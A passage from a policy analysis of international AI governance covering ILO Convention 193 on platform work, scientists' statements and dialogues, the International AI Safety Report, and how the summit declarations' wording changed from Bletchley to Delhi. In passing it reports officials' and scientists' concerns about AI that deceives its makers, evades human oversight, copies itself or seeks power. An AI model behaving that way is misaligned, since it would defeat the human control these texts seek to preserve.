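Convention 193 applies to automated systems that monitor or evaluate work or produce decisions about it, whether or not they use AI, according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*. The convention's text (ILO, *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, 2026) never mentions AI.

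A food delivery rider in a country that has ratified the treaty would have several new rights. Before she starts, the platform must tell her that software allocates orders and rates her, and how far this affects her access to work (Article 13). It must also tell workers' organisations. If the software later locks her out for suspected fraud, she can ask for a written explanation and a review, and the platform must have "appropriate human involvement" (Article 15). The country's law must forbid lockouts that are discriminatory or otherwise unlawful (Article 17). She can also ask to see the platform's data about her and have it corrected or deleted, within the limits of data retention laws (Article 16).

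These rights mostly begin after the software has made its decision. The rider may earn nothing while she waits, and the only deadline is a ban on "unreasonable delay". Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information (Article 24), and a company could cite this duty to justify vague explanations.

De Stefano reads the text generously, taking a review to mean that a person looks at the facts and can reverse the outcome, because asking the same software again would be pointless. That is sensible, but the wording is "appropriate human involvement", and a platform's lawyers will probably argue that a brief check by an employee is enough. National courts and parliaments will have to settle the question. De Stefano's model treaty, which shows what the unions had hoped for, included procedures for consultation, bargaining and impact assessment of automated systems, and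 also covered systems that only partly automate a decision. The adopted text instead has a general duty to ensure "responsible use" consistent with workers' fundamental rights (Article 14). Those rights include collective bargaining, so a union can argue that bargaining over software is implied, though the argument may fail.

| Demand | Paris pledge | Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|
| A say before AI is introduced | Companies promote dialogue with workers' representatives | Platforms inform workers and their organisations but need not consult them |
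| Collective bargaining | Named as one form of dialogue | A right for platform workers, with no specific duty to bargain over software |
| Limits on surveillance | Protection from "misuse" | Limits on how platforms use personal data |
| Human decisions on jobs and pay | No clause | Explanation and review afterwards |
| Data-labelling workers | Standards for suppliers, including living wages | Same rights as other platform workers, if a platform organises their work |
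| Legal force | None | Binding on states that ratify |

Human Rights Watch confirms that the convention covers people who label data or moderate content through online platforms. But many do this work as ordinary employees in an outsourcing company's offices. They seem to fall outside the convention unless that company counts as a platform or as part of a platform's subcontracting chain. For workers the convention leaves out, the wording of the Paris pledge promises more.

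Most employees managed by automated systems, such as warehouse workers whose targets come from an algorithm, gain nothing directly from Convention 193 because their employers are not platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that European data protection law reaches beyond platforms, but its main rule on automated decisions applies only to those made without any human involvement. IndustriALL hopes that the convention will set a precedent for other workplaces. It has also secured ILO conclusions on AI in manufacturing, which it considers an important step, although the tasks they give the ILO are mostly research, training and sharing good practice.

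Some supporters of platform workers found the convention too narrow in another way. Hiriyur (2026), in *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion*, argues that it overlooks the combined disadvantages of workers from marginalised groups. After consulting unions and employers, a government can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers that raise special problems, but it must give the ILO its reasons.

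The convention binds only the countries that ratify it and comes into force a year after the second ratification. To be in force when the Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027, it would have needed two ratifications within nine days of its adoption. Unions have begun campaigning country by country. In Mauritius, a delegation that included construction and metal workers met the labour minister on 7 September 2026 to ask for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, the international federation of building workers' unions.

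## Scientists' statements, reports and conferences

Nobody outside government has a vote at the AI summits, but scientists have come closest to a permanent role. They published statements just before the first two summits and held conferences around the later ones. They also write the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and has appeared shortly before each summit since.

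### Statements before Bletchley and Seoul

On 24 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2023) published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Bengio and Hinton did much of the research behind modern AI, and their co-authors included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. One of their main demands was that companies and governments spend at least a third of their AI research funding on safety and ethical use (Mukherjee, 2023, *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*).

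The journal Science published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Its 25 authors wanted governments to introduce:

- "safety cases", in which a developer has to show with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits, as aviation companies already do
- access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development
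- compulsory reporting of incidents, and protection for whistleblowers
- rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities
- powers to license exceptionally capable systems, or to halt their development

They also wanted much more funding for public institutions. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) contrasts the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the FDA regulates food and medicines for a whole country and the institute had only just started. Philip Torr, a co-author, said it was time to go "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

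No government seems to have replied to either version. The Star's *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk* (2024) reported the Science paper alongside Rishi Sunak's plan to tell other leaders that managing AI's risks was one of their "most profound responsibilities". He would probably have said this without the paper. Like the unions' letter before Bletchley, each version came out too late to have much effect on the summit that followed.

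### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A smaller group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The organisers waited until 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, to release the group's statement, presumably to catch the attention of attendees.

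The 19 signatories included an OECD official and a former head of the British government's Office for AI. Their statement, in English and Chinese, appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They make the same demand for a third of research spending, but some of their other requests are more drastic. They want governments to make developers register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also want governments to define "red lines" and require anyone running a system that crosses one to shut down every copy immediately.

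The International Dialogues on AI Safety group has met four more times, according to its own *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Main request | Reported contact with officials |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration, audits and red lines | An OECD official signed |
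| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself without human control, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps to build weapons of mass destruction | Senior Chinese officials, on the second day |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements on preparing for AI emergencies | Policymakers, and a former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that other countries can verify | Senior Chinese officials |
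| London, April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | None |

In Venice, participants looked for ways to enforce the red lines they had drawn in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* offered one answer, that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. No AI summit has come close to agreeing on such a penalty.

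Only the Ditchley statement was timed to a summit. The Venice meeting took place five months before the Paris summit. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) dates the London meeting to 17–19 April, two months after the Delhi summit. The scientists had found they could talk to officials without a summit. The clearest official response to any of these texts was to the Beijing statement. The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about it, though this did not commit them to anything.

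Diplomats call such meetings "track II", or unofficial talks between influential people who do not represent their governments. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) call such talks a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Their study came out on the same day as the Ditchley statement. Fynn Heide was not a neutral judge, since he had signed that statement and later ran the organisation behind the dialogues.

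### The report that governments commissioned

The British government had planned an international scientific report before either of the October 2023 public statements came out, so neither can have prompted the idea, though scientists may have suggested it privately. By 19 October, according to Fortune (2023), the government had proposed that academics from different countries write an annual "state of the science" report summarising existing research on AI safety. Governments backed the plan at Bletchley, and Britain asked Bengio to lead the work.

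The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give most of the power to the chair, Yoshua Bengio. He chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decisions on the report's scope and wording. Governments nominate the members of an expert advisory panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

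If a panel member objects to a passage, for example because they think it exaggerates the danger of losing control of AI, the secretariat collects the comment and Bengio tries to reach agreement with the whole panel. If that fails, he decides. The member then sees a near-final version and can ask for a note of dissent in a footnote or appendix. A government's nominee can therefore record an objection but cannot delete a sentence. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

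The writers also have to describe disagreements among experts in the text. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. Computer Weekly covered it under the headline "Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety". This result was frustrating for ministers who wanted to know what to do, but it would have been worse to present experts as agreeing when they did not.

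The report's writers may not recommend policies. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published on his website, Bengio explained that the report makes no recommendations, "as requested". Seven of the Science paper's 25 authors, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao, had roles in the 2025 edition. Their Science paper called for licensing and powers to halt development, but in the report they could only set out the evidence.

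On the five-degree scale, the report's writers reach "drafting" and its chair reaches "deciding", which no other outsider has done in any part of the summit process. This applies only to the report, since governments write the declarations.

### Three editions and three summits

The interim edition came out days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), is 298 pages long and came out 12 days before the Paris summit. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February, 13 days before the Delhi summit.

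| | Interim, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Bodies with a nominee on the panel | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| Civil society reviewers | Four British organisations thanked for comments | 19 organisations | 30 organisations |
| Industry reviewers | None listed | 14 companies | 18 companies |
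| Ministers' forewords | UK, South Korea | UK, France | UK, India |

A minister from the host country signed a foreword each time, so the hosts at least wanted to be associated with the report. Evidence that leaders used it is harder to find. Before the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan said the interim edition would "play a substantial role" in the discussions there, but this was a prediction, and she was the minister who had paid for the report.

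The French and British ministers wrote that the report, which had 96 contributors, laid the foundation for important discussions at the Paris summit. But according to The Straits Times, Russell felt that the summit had shifted its focus from risk to "commercial opportunities", and that talk of safety had moved to back rooms and side discussions, mainly because of American pressure.

The British AI minister promised that the Delhi summit would "showcase" the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Computer Weekly expected the report to inform the diplomatic talks (*Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw praised safety testing but also asked for fair access to computing power and data.

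The panel sees drafts well before the public does, so the report may still influence a summit's declaration even when it is published less than two weeks beforehand. Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian nominee in the first two editions, went on to chair the safety working group for the Delhi summit. He could bring what he had read to a group that was writing texts for governments, an opportunity that a rights group reading the report on publication day did not have.

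The United States had a nominee on the panel until at least July 2025 but does not appear on the 2026 list. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they disliked the content or were leaving yet another international project. Their departure did not delay publication because the rules did not require every government's approval, a requirement that might have sunk the text.

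Bengio's team also had trouble keeping up with the technology. Writing for the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced a model, o3, that did much better than its predecessors on several of the hardest tests. Bengio added a note about these results. In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter updates between editions, starting with one by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

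### Conferences in Paris and Delhi

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. The summit opened in the same city on 10 February. According to ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that took part, the conference's speakers and guests came from universities, companies, governments and civil society.

The Indian summit had its own research symposium, but the association stayed in Paris for its second conference, held at UNESCO's headquarters in February 2026. The programme covered both safety and ethics. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms, where speakers presented one index of AI and human rights and another of AI and democratic values. One speaker came from WITNESS, which helps people document human rights abuses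 on video. Other participants discussed the strategic risks of generative AI. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports that the conference stressed the need for international red lines to keep AI consistent with human rights. The idea of red lines had appeared earlier in the Ditchley and Beijing statements, and the conference put it in the language of rights groups.

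The Paris Peace Forum (2026) and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, held a roundtable alongside the conference on who should pay for research into how people might misuse AI. The roundtable began a consultation of researchers and funders in ten countries, which led to a white paper that July.

Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the Paris conference, and calls it the most important AI governance meeting of the year. The attendance is impressive for a second conference, but the ranking is hard to defend because nobody there could commit a government to anything.

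AI Safety Connect holds events around summits and UN meetings to bring safety researchers and officials together. Nicolas Miailhe, one of its founders, has found it difficult to attract the American government. His chief of staff, Uma Kalkar, told Axios (2025) that the events had drawn Americans, though "not necessarily always government presence".

### Why scientists got a standing role

Governments asked scientists for a regular report partly because they needed independent expertise. In 2023 few ministries could judge whether a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, and the companies that could judge had an interest in the answer. Most of the leading experts who did not work for those companies were professors.

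Expertise alone would not have got scientists into the summits. Unions know how automated management affects workers, yet the UK government excluded them from the Bletchley summit. Scientists also offered governments something useful that carried little political risk. A minister can welcome a report that makes no recommendations and then do nothing, but welcoming a union's demand for collective bargaining would mean taking a side against employers.

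The ban on recommendations also allowed rivals to share a document. China, the United States and the European Union all had nominees on the panel in 2025, and they would not have agreed on a list of policies. A rights group cannot easily work under such a ban, since it exists to ask for policies.

Governments also kept some influence over the scientists through the panel, the secretariat and funding. According to the UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, members are to promote the findings in their own countries as well as advise the chair. The arrangement suits both sides because it gives scientists readers in 29 capitals and governments an authoritative text that does not prescribe policy.

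The report's role is less secure than three editions in three years might suggest. The UK government (2025) says it will provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The UN's own scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs according to Brookings, now also competes with the report for governments' attention.

### Which scientists, and from where

The contributor lists show that influence over the text is concentrated in a few rich countries. Of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group, 16 worked at institutions in the United States and none at institutions in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The 2026 report had 33 named writers besides the chair, and only one, from Concordia AI in Beijing, appears to have worked outside Europe and North America.

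The advisory panel is much more international than the group of writers, with nominees from Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. However, panel members only advise, so the report's most diverse group of contributors has the least power. The panel's countries are those that Britain invited to Bletchley in 2023. As a result, about two-thirds of the more than 90 countries that signed the Delhi declaration have no nominee.

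Not all the nominees are scientists. At least 17 of the 33 panel members in January 2025 worked for a government, a government agency or an international organisation. Eight came from universities or research institutes and three from companies, including Sony. By July 2025 the American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Such nominees may know what their ministers need, but they make the panel look less like independent peer review. This matters less because they cannot change the text themselves.

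The choice of disciplines is easier to defend. A report on what the most advanced models can do needs computer scientists, and Bengio also recruited economists, lawyers and social scientists. Alondra Nelson, Marietje Schaake and Arvind Narayanan have been senior advisers since the interim edition. Nelson and Schaake both pressed for wider participation at Bletchley. Narayanan, of Princeton, is a prominent sceptic about predictions of superintelligence, so the list is not limited to people who fear extinction.

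The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage and the gap between countries in AI research to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues said that evidence is most uncertain there and that other bodies, including the UN panel, would cover the broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable if the other bodies do the work, but AI-ethics researchers and rights groups lost a place where governments had to read about their subjects alongside cyberattacks and loss of control.

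Several writers who specialised in those subjects were also missing from the new writing team, including Deborah Raji, known for research on biased facial recognition, and Emma Strubell, who studies AI's energy use. Chinasa Okolo, who with Alanoca later criticised the Delhi summit, had left too. They may have had other work, or the team may no longer have needed their expertise.

Four British organisations commented on the interim edition, and by 2026 the secretariat had widened the pool to include reviewers from Kenya, India and Rwanda. The 2024 rules do not mention these reviewers or explain how they are selected. Many come from countries with a nominee on the panel, which suggests that panel members propose organisations they know. For example, the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents Australia's panel member together with four Australian reviewing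 bodies.

Most of the civil society reviewers are think tanks, research institutes and learned societies. One is Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, which belongs on the other list. Amnesty International and Access Now did not review the 2025 or 2026 edition, nor did any trade union. The lack of a union is a weakness, because the 2026 edition still has a section on the labour market. Well-known economists advised on the report, but they study jobs mostly through statistics. A union could have told the writers what its members see when an employer installs a new system. Adding one would be a small change, since 48 organisations reviewed the last edition.

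## How the wording of the summit declarations changed

Governments write the summit declarations, so these texts are the best record of what they agreed. Comparing them shows which words governments accepted each year, but not who persuaded them.

There are five texts to compare, because Seoul produced one from leaders and one from ministers. The Bletchley text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and both Seoul texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The French presidency released the AI Action Summit statement on 11 February 2025. The Indian text is in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

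### Seven questions for five texts

| Question | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is civil society's role? | Partner: it and others "will need to work together" | Partner: "active multi-stakeholder collaboration" | Partner in one task: "to identify thresholds" for severe risk | Participant: its "representatives" attended | Not named; "multistakeholder engagement" |
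| Workers and unions? | "employment", as a field where AI is in use | Nothing | "reduce the burden on employees" | "working conditions and social dialogue" | "skilling and reskilling" |
| Human rights? | "protect human rights and fundamental freedoms" | "the rule of law and human rights" | "protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms" | "human rights based" AI | Nothing |
| Inclusion? | "inclusive AI and bridging the digital divide" | "inclusivity" as one of three linked goals | Benefits "for all, including vulnerable groups" | "narrow the inequalities" | "uplift all sections of society" |
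| Gravest risk? | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "broad range of risks" | "severe risks" | "risks of AI to information integrity" | "potential security aspects" |
| Duty to report back? | None | None; an annex mentions an intention to "report progress" on safety science | None; an "ambition" to have proposals before Paris | None; later meetings will "follow up on our commitments" | None |
| Who signed? | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 89 countries, the EU and a UN fund |

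### Civil society's place in the texts

The Bletchley Declaration names civil society, but the New Delhi Declaration does not. The word "multistakeholder", which is not in the Bletchley Declaration, appears twice in the New Delhi Declaration.

In the Bletchley declaration, governments wrote that all actors had a role in making AI safe, and listed civil society alongside nations and companies. They also wanted international collaboration to involve a broad range of partners, but only "as appropriate".

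The ministers at Seoul went further, planning to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This is the only passage in the five texts that gives outsiders both a task and a date. The Paris Statement does not mention these thresholds. *Leaked*, a report by the AI policy publication Transformer, had already noted their absence from a draft.

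The Paris text mentions civil society only among those who "gathered" for the summit. The "we" in the next lines ("we have identified priorities") could be read to include civil society, although Komaitis reported that only governments had contributed to the text. In the Delhi text, "we" clearly excludes civil society, because it refers to participants "from countries and international organizations". The Delhi text does mention industry, whose voluntary measures governments recognise as important, and scientific communities, which a new network is supposed to connect.

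None of the texts gives civil society a part in deciding anything.

### Workers, human rights and inclusion

The word "worker" does not appear in any of the five texts, and none of them mentions trade unions. The Seoul ministers came closest to promising protection when they supported using AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to lighten employees' work "while protecting rights and safety".

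The Paris declaration includes "social dialogue", a term unions use for negotiation and consultation among governments, employers and workers. The term appears in a sentence about observatories that would study AI's effects on jobs and help "to use AI to foster" better skills, working conditions and social dialogue. Unions had asked for nearly the reverse, a dialogue about AI before employers introduced it. The Delhi text refers to workers only as a workforce to train.

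The Paris Statement mentions human rights three times, as often as the Bletchley Declaration, but its commitment is weaker. At Bletchley, governments listed human rights alongside fairness, privacy and other issues and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". In Paris, they underlined the need for "a global reflection" on human rights, consumer protection, intellectual property and several other subjects. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* criticised the summit for putting rapid development ahead of protecting people. The group, which defends freedom of expression, called for AI governance based on human rights and a multistakeholder approach, although the statement already contained both phrases.

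The Delhi declaration does not mention rights of any kind. Governments promised to respect "national sovereignty" and "national laws" instead. Sovereignty had not appeared in the earlier texts.

The meaning of inclusion changed too. At Bletchley, inclusion mostly meant including countries, as in the plan for an "internationally inclusive" research network. The Seoul leaders added language, culture and gender, and promised to include "a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. France put the word "inclusive" in the title of its statement.

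The Delhi text does not use the words "inclusive" or "inclusion", but it includes part of the idea. Governments recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable and of removing structural barriers to research infrastructure. A university that cannot pay for computing power may find this more useful than a reference to diversity. However, these points concern who can use AI, and the only participation the text mentions is in "social and economic activities", not in decisions about AI.

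### How risk disappeared

The word "risk", including compounds such as "risk-based", appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, 22 times in the Seoul Ministerial Statement and once in the Paris Statement. The Delhi declaration does not contain "risk", "safety" or "harm".

The Seoul ministers were the most specific about risks. They described two severe ones: AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The only risk the Paris declaration mentioned was to the integrity of information. Reporters Without Borders welcomed this addition in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* but complained that governments had not committed to concrete measures. Governments had already expressed concern about disinformation at Bletchley.

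A sentence from the 2023 Bletchley declaration seems to reappear in a much milder form in the 2026 Delhi declaration. In 2023, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

A common explanation for vague declarations is that too many governments have to agree on them, which fits Paris and Delhi but not Seoul. Jessica Galissaire, who co-wrote the ranking of ten civil society priorities after the Paris summit, told Euronews (2025) that looking for the smallest common denominator often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". In Seoul, however, ministers from 27 countries agreed on a much more precise text than the leaders of ten countries had the day before.

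New signatories do not account for the whole change either. Of the 28 countries on the original Bletchley list, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the Delhi text. These 26 governments had accepted a warning of catastrophe in 2023, but in 2026, in some cases with different ministers, they accepted a declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

### Who has to report back

No government has to report on what it has done to carry out any of the five texts. At Bletchley, governments encouraged AI developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but set no such expectation for themselves. At Seoul, the leaders attached a statement on safety science in which they said they intended to "report progress", but did not specify to whom or when. In Paris, governments said they looked forward to following up at events including a summit in Kigali and a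 UNESCO forum in Thailand.

The Delhi declaration emphasizes more than the others that nothing in it is compulsory. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in roughly three pages. Governments "take note" of seven products of the summit, including a charter on access to AI and a guide to workforce training. In diplomatic language, this means acknowledging that a document exists without approving it.

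### Counting the signatories

*From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that China signed neither text at Seoul, though it had signed at Bletchley and signed again in Paris. Brazil and Ireland are also missing from both Seoul lists of signatories, although the EU signed on behalf of its members.

The Paris total is less certain. The first list has 73 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice. Without the duplicate, it has 57 countries, six intergovernmental bodies (such as the UN and the OECD), the eight outside bodies (including Sciences Po and Hugging Face), and "PMIA", apparently the French initials of the Global Partnership on AI, for a total of 72. A copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia and lists only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission.

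The Canadian list therefore omits the eight outside bodies. It is headed "Signatory countries", so Canadian officials may have left most organisations out. Alternatively, France may have decided that its first list was a mistake. Either way, the eight bodies' status as signatories looks doubtful. Reporters Without Borders counted 62 signatories and CSIS 61. The total may also have grown, because the French presidency said on the day that more countries could still join (Business Recorder, *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025).

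The minister Ashwini Vaishnaw first announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the Delhi declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit:88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That makes 89 countries, so Hickok and colleagues' figure of "more than 90 countries" is slightly too high unless others joined by mid-March.

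### The drafts of the Paris Statement

Reuters saw a draft of the Paris Statement dated 30 January 2025. Its story, *Paris AI Summit Raises Concerns Over Job Losses, Workforce Impact* (2025), carried by Allwork.Space, highlighted the passages on market concentration, human rights and a multistakeholder approach. Transformer published the whole draft, so readers can compare these passages with the final text.

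The final AI Action Summit statement kept almost all of the draft's wording on market concentration, human rights and multistakeholder dialogue. It still listed "avoiding market concentration" as a priority, with no comma after the phrase, so the sentence seems to blame concentration for "driving industrial recovery". The same three mentions of human rights remained. The statement also kept "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" but added a footnote, "In line with the World Summit on the Information Society", which refers to two UN meetings, in 2003 and 2005, that dealt with governing the internet. The footnote was probably a late addition, because it is missing from a copy of the statement that the Council of the EU, where member governments meet, circulated on 7 February.

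The European unions' letter to Macron against monopolies cannot be the source of the phrase on market concentration, because they sent it on 10 February, 11 days after the date of a draft that already contained the phrase. Unions may have raised the subject months earlier in the contact group on work, or French officials may have wanted to help French companies compete with American ones. The two drafts are equally consistent with both explanations.

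The negotiations also weakened the text in ways that a comparison of these two versions doesn't show. Frank Hersey of MLex, a regulatory news service, saw an earlier draft and reports in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (2025) that it promised "clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. Such monitoring would have been close to the report card on companies' promises that experts had proposed in the French consultation. In the text of 30 January, governments only "note" the commitments, and a reference to the network of AI safety institutes is gone.

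On 4 February, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) described successive drafts as retreating on human rights, job protections, the environment and global governance. Most of the bargaining over these subjects therefore seems to have happened before the leaked draft.

EU governments regularly took part in that bargaining. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and asked for written comments. The version of 4 February reflected their feedback. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that they had all approved it by the evening of 6 February. On the five-degree scale, their role was drafting followed by deciding, and no outside group is known to have had a comparable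 role. The organisers of the French citizens' consultation held their first public presentation in Paris on 7 February, the day after the governments' approval was complete.

Even then the text was not final. The copy that EU governments received on 7 February contains the sentence "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The published statement does not mention this mapping, which came from the contact group that Singh and Verdier chaired and in which civil society had seats. Instead, as in the leaked draft, governments only take note of discussions in international forums. It is unclear whether two versions were circulating or someone changed the sentence twice.

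### Checking the criticism of the Delhi text

Hickok and colleagues write that the New Delhi Declaration formally recognises multistakeholder cooperation but falls short on human rights and has no mechanism for tracking whether governments carry out their voluntary commitments.

The text of the India declaration supports these criticisms. It does not mention human rights, so "falls short" is, if anything, too mild. It also has no tracking mechanism, but neither did any of the earlier declarations. The recognition of multistakeholder cooperation is limited. In the preamble, governments call for "multistakeholder engagement", and in the conclusion they expect the summit to strengthen a "multistakeholder approach", but they do not identify the stakeholders or what they would do.

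DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) also criticises the declaration, calling it "a bold start" with "gaping silences". The gaps are clear, but a text that takes note of so many voluntary initiatives does not seem bold. Amnesty International objects to "soft governance instruments" at every summit and wants binding prohibitions on technologies that are incompatible with human rights, which no declaration of this type could provide, however well governments worded it.

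*India AI Summit*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, found that the summit's sessions had largely neglected the same subjects, including bias in welfare systems and poor conditions for data workers. It also listed job losses as "marginal or absent", which is a little harsh, since several sessions dealt with them. The institute was more hopeful about the OECD's guidance on responsible AI, which was issued during the summit and covers how companies should check for harm.

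Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, travelled to Delhi to build alliances with other organisations from the Global South. At parallel events, its members called for global mechanisms to make AI systems meet human rights standards. Derechos Digitales (2026) describes the distance between those debates and the declaration as "evident and alarming".

The timing partly explains that distance. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened. The final version differs from that draft only in its list of countries and in corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation, such as "complimentarily" to "complementarity". The arguments that outside groups made in Delhi that week, including at the Global Network Initiative's meeting on 17 February, did not change the declaration's substance.

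## Which commitments can be traced to outside groups

Outside groups can more plausibly claim to have influenced the funds, networks and company pledges launched at summits than the summit declarations. Several projects launched in Paris resembled requests made in the French consultation, but some would probably have gone ahead without it.

### Four questions about a claim of influence

Suppose a digital rights group asks a host government for a public register of the facial recognition systems its police use, and the summit announces one. Four questions help to judge whether the group can take credit:

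1. Did the group make its request before the government decided?
2. Did the host already want a register?
3. Did anything specific to the request carry over?
4. Did anyone carry out the promise?

A request that comes after a decision cannot have caused it. If a group asks for a register of the AI systems police use, and the host government already wanted one, the group may have sped it up, but the announcement is weak evidence of influence. Specific content is much better evidence. If the group also made the unusual suggestion that police list the systems they tried and rejected, and the official register does this, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Whether the promise is kept doesn't affect who caused it, although the group gains little if it isn't.

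Few claims from the summits have evidence on all four points. Partnership on AI makes one of the better-supported claims in *The AI Action Summit*, where it says it informed the employers' pledge on AI at work. The pledge has an unusually detailed clause on data labelling.

The test probably misses some influence. An adviser who hears an idea over dinner may put it into a plan without recording where it came from, and the person who suggested it would have no proof.

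### Current AI

The largest project launched in Paris was Current AI, a non-profit that funds AI for public benefit. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* announced an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Some accounts give the same figures in euros. One of Current AI's three funding areas is data, including local datasets on subjects such as healthcare.

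*Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France contributed €100 million to Current AI, whose other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, previously ran Mozilla's AI strategy. She wants a "public option" for AI that anyone can use free of charge, like the World Wide Web. A farmer in rural India, for example, might photograph a dying plant and get advice in her own language.

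Outsiders, including the experts in the French consultation, had asked for AI in the public interest before the summit. But the French government's AI Commission had proposed an international fund for such projects in March 2024, six months before the consultation opened. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, the report on the online vote, mentions this proposal.

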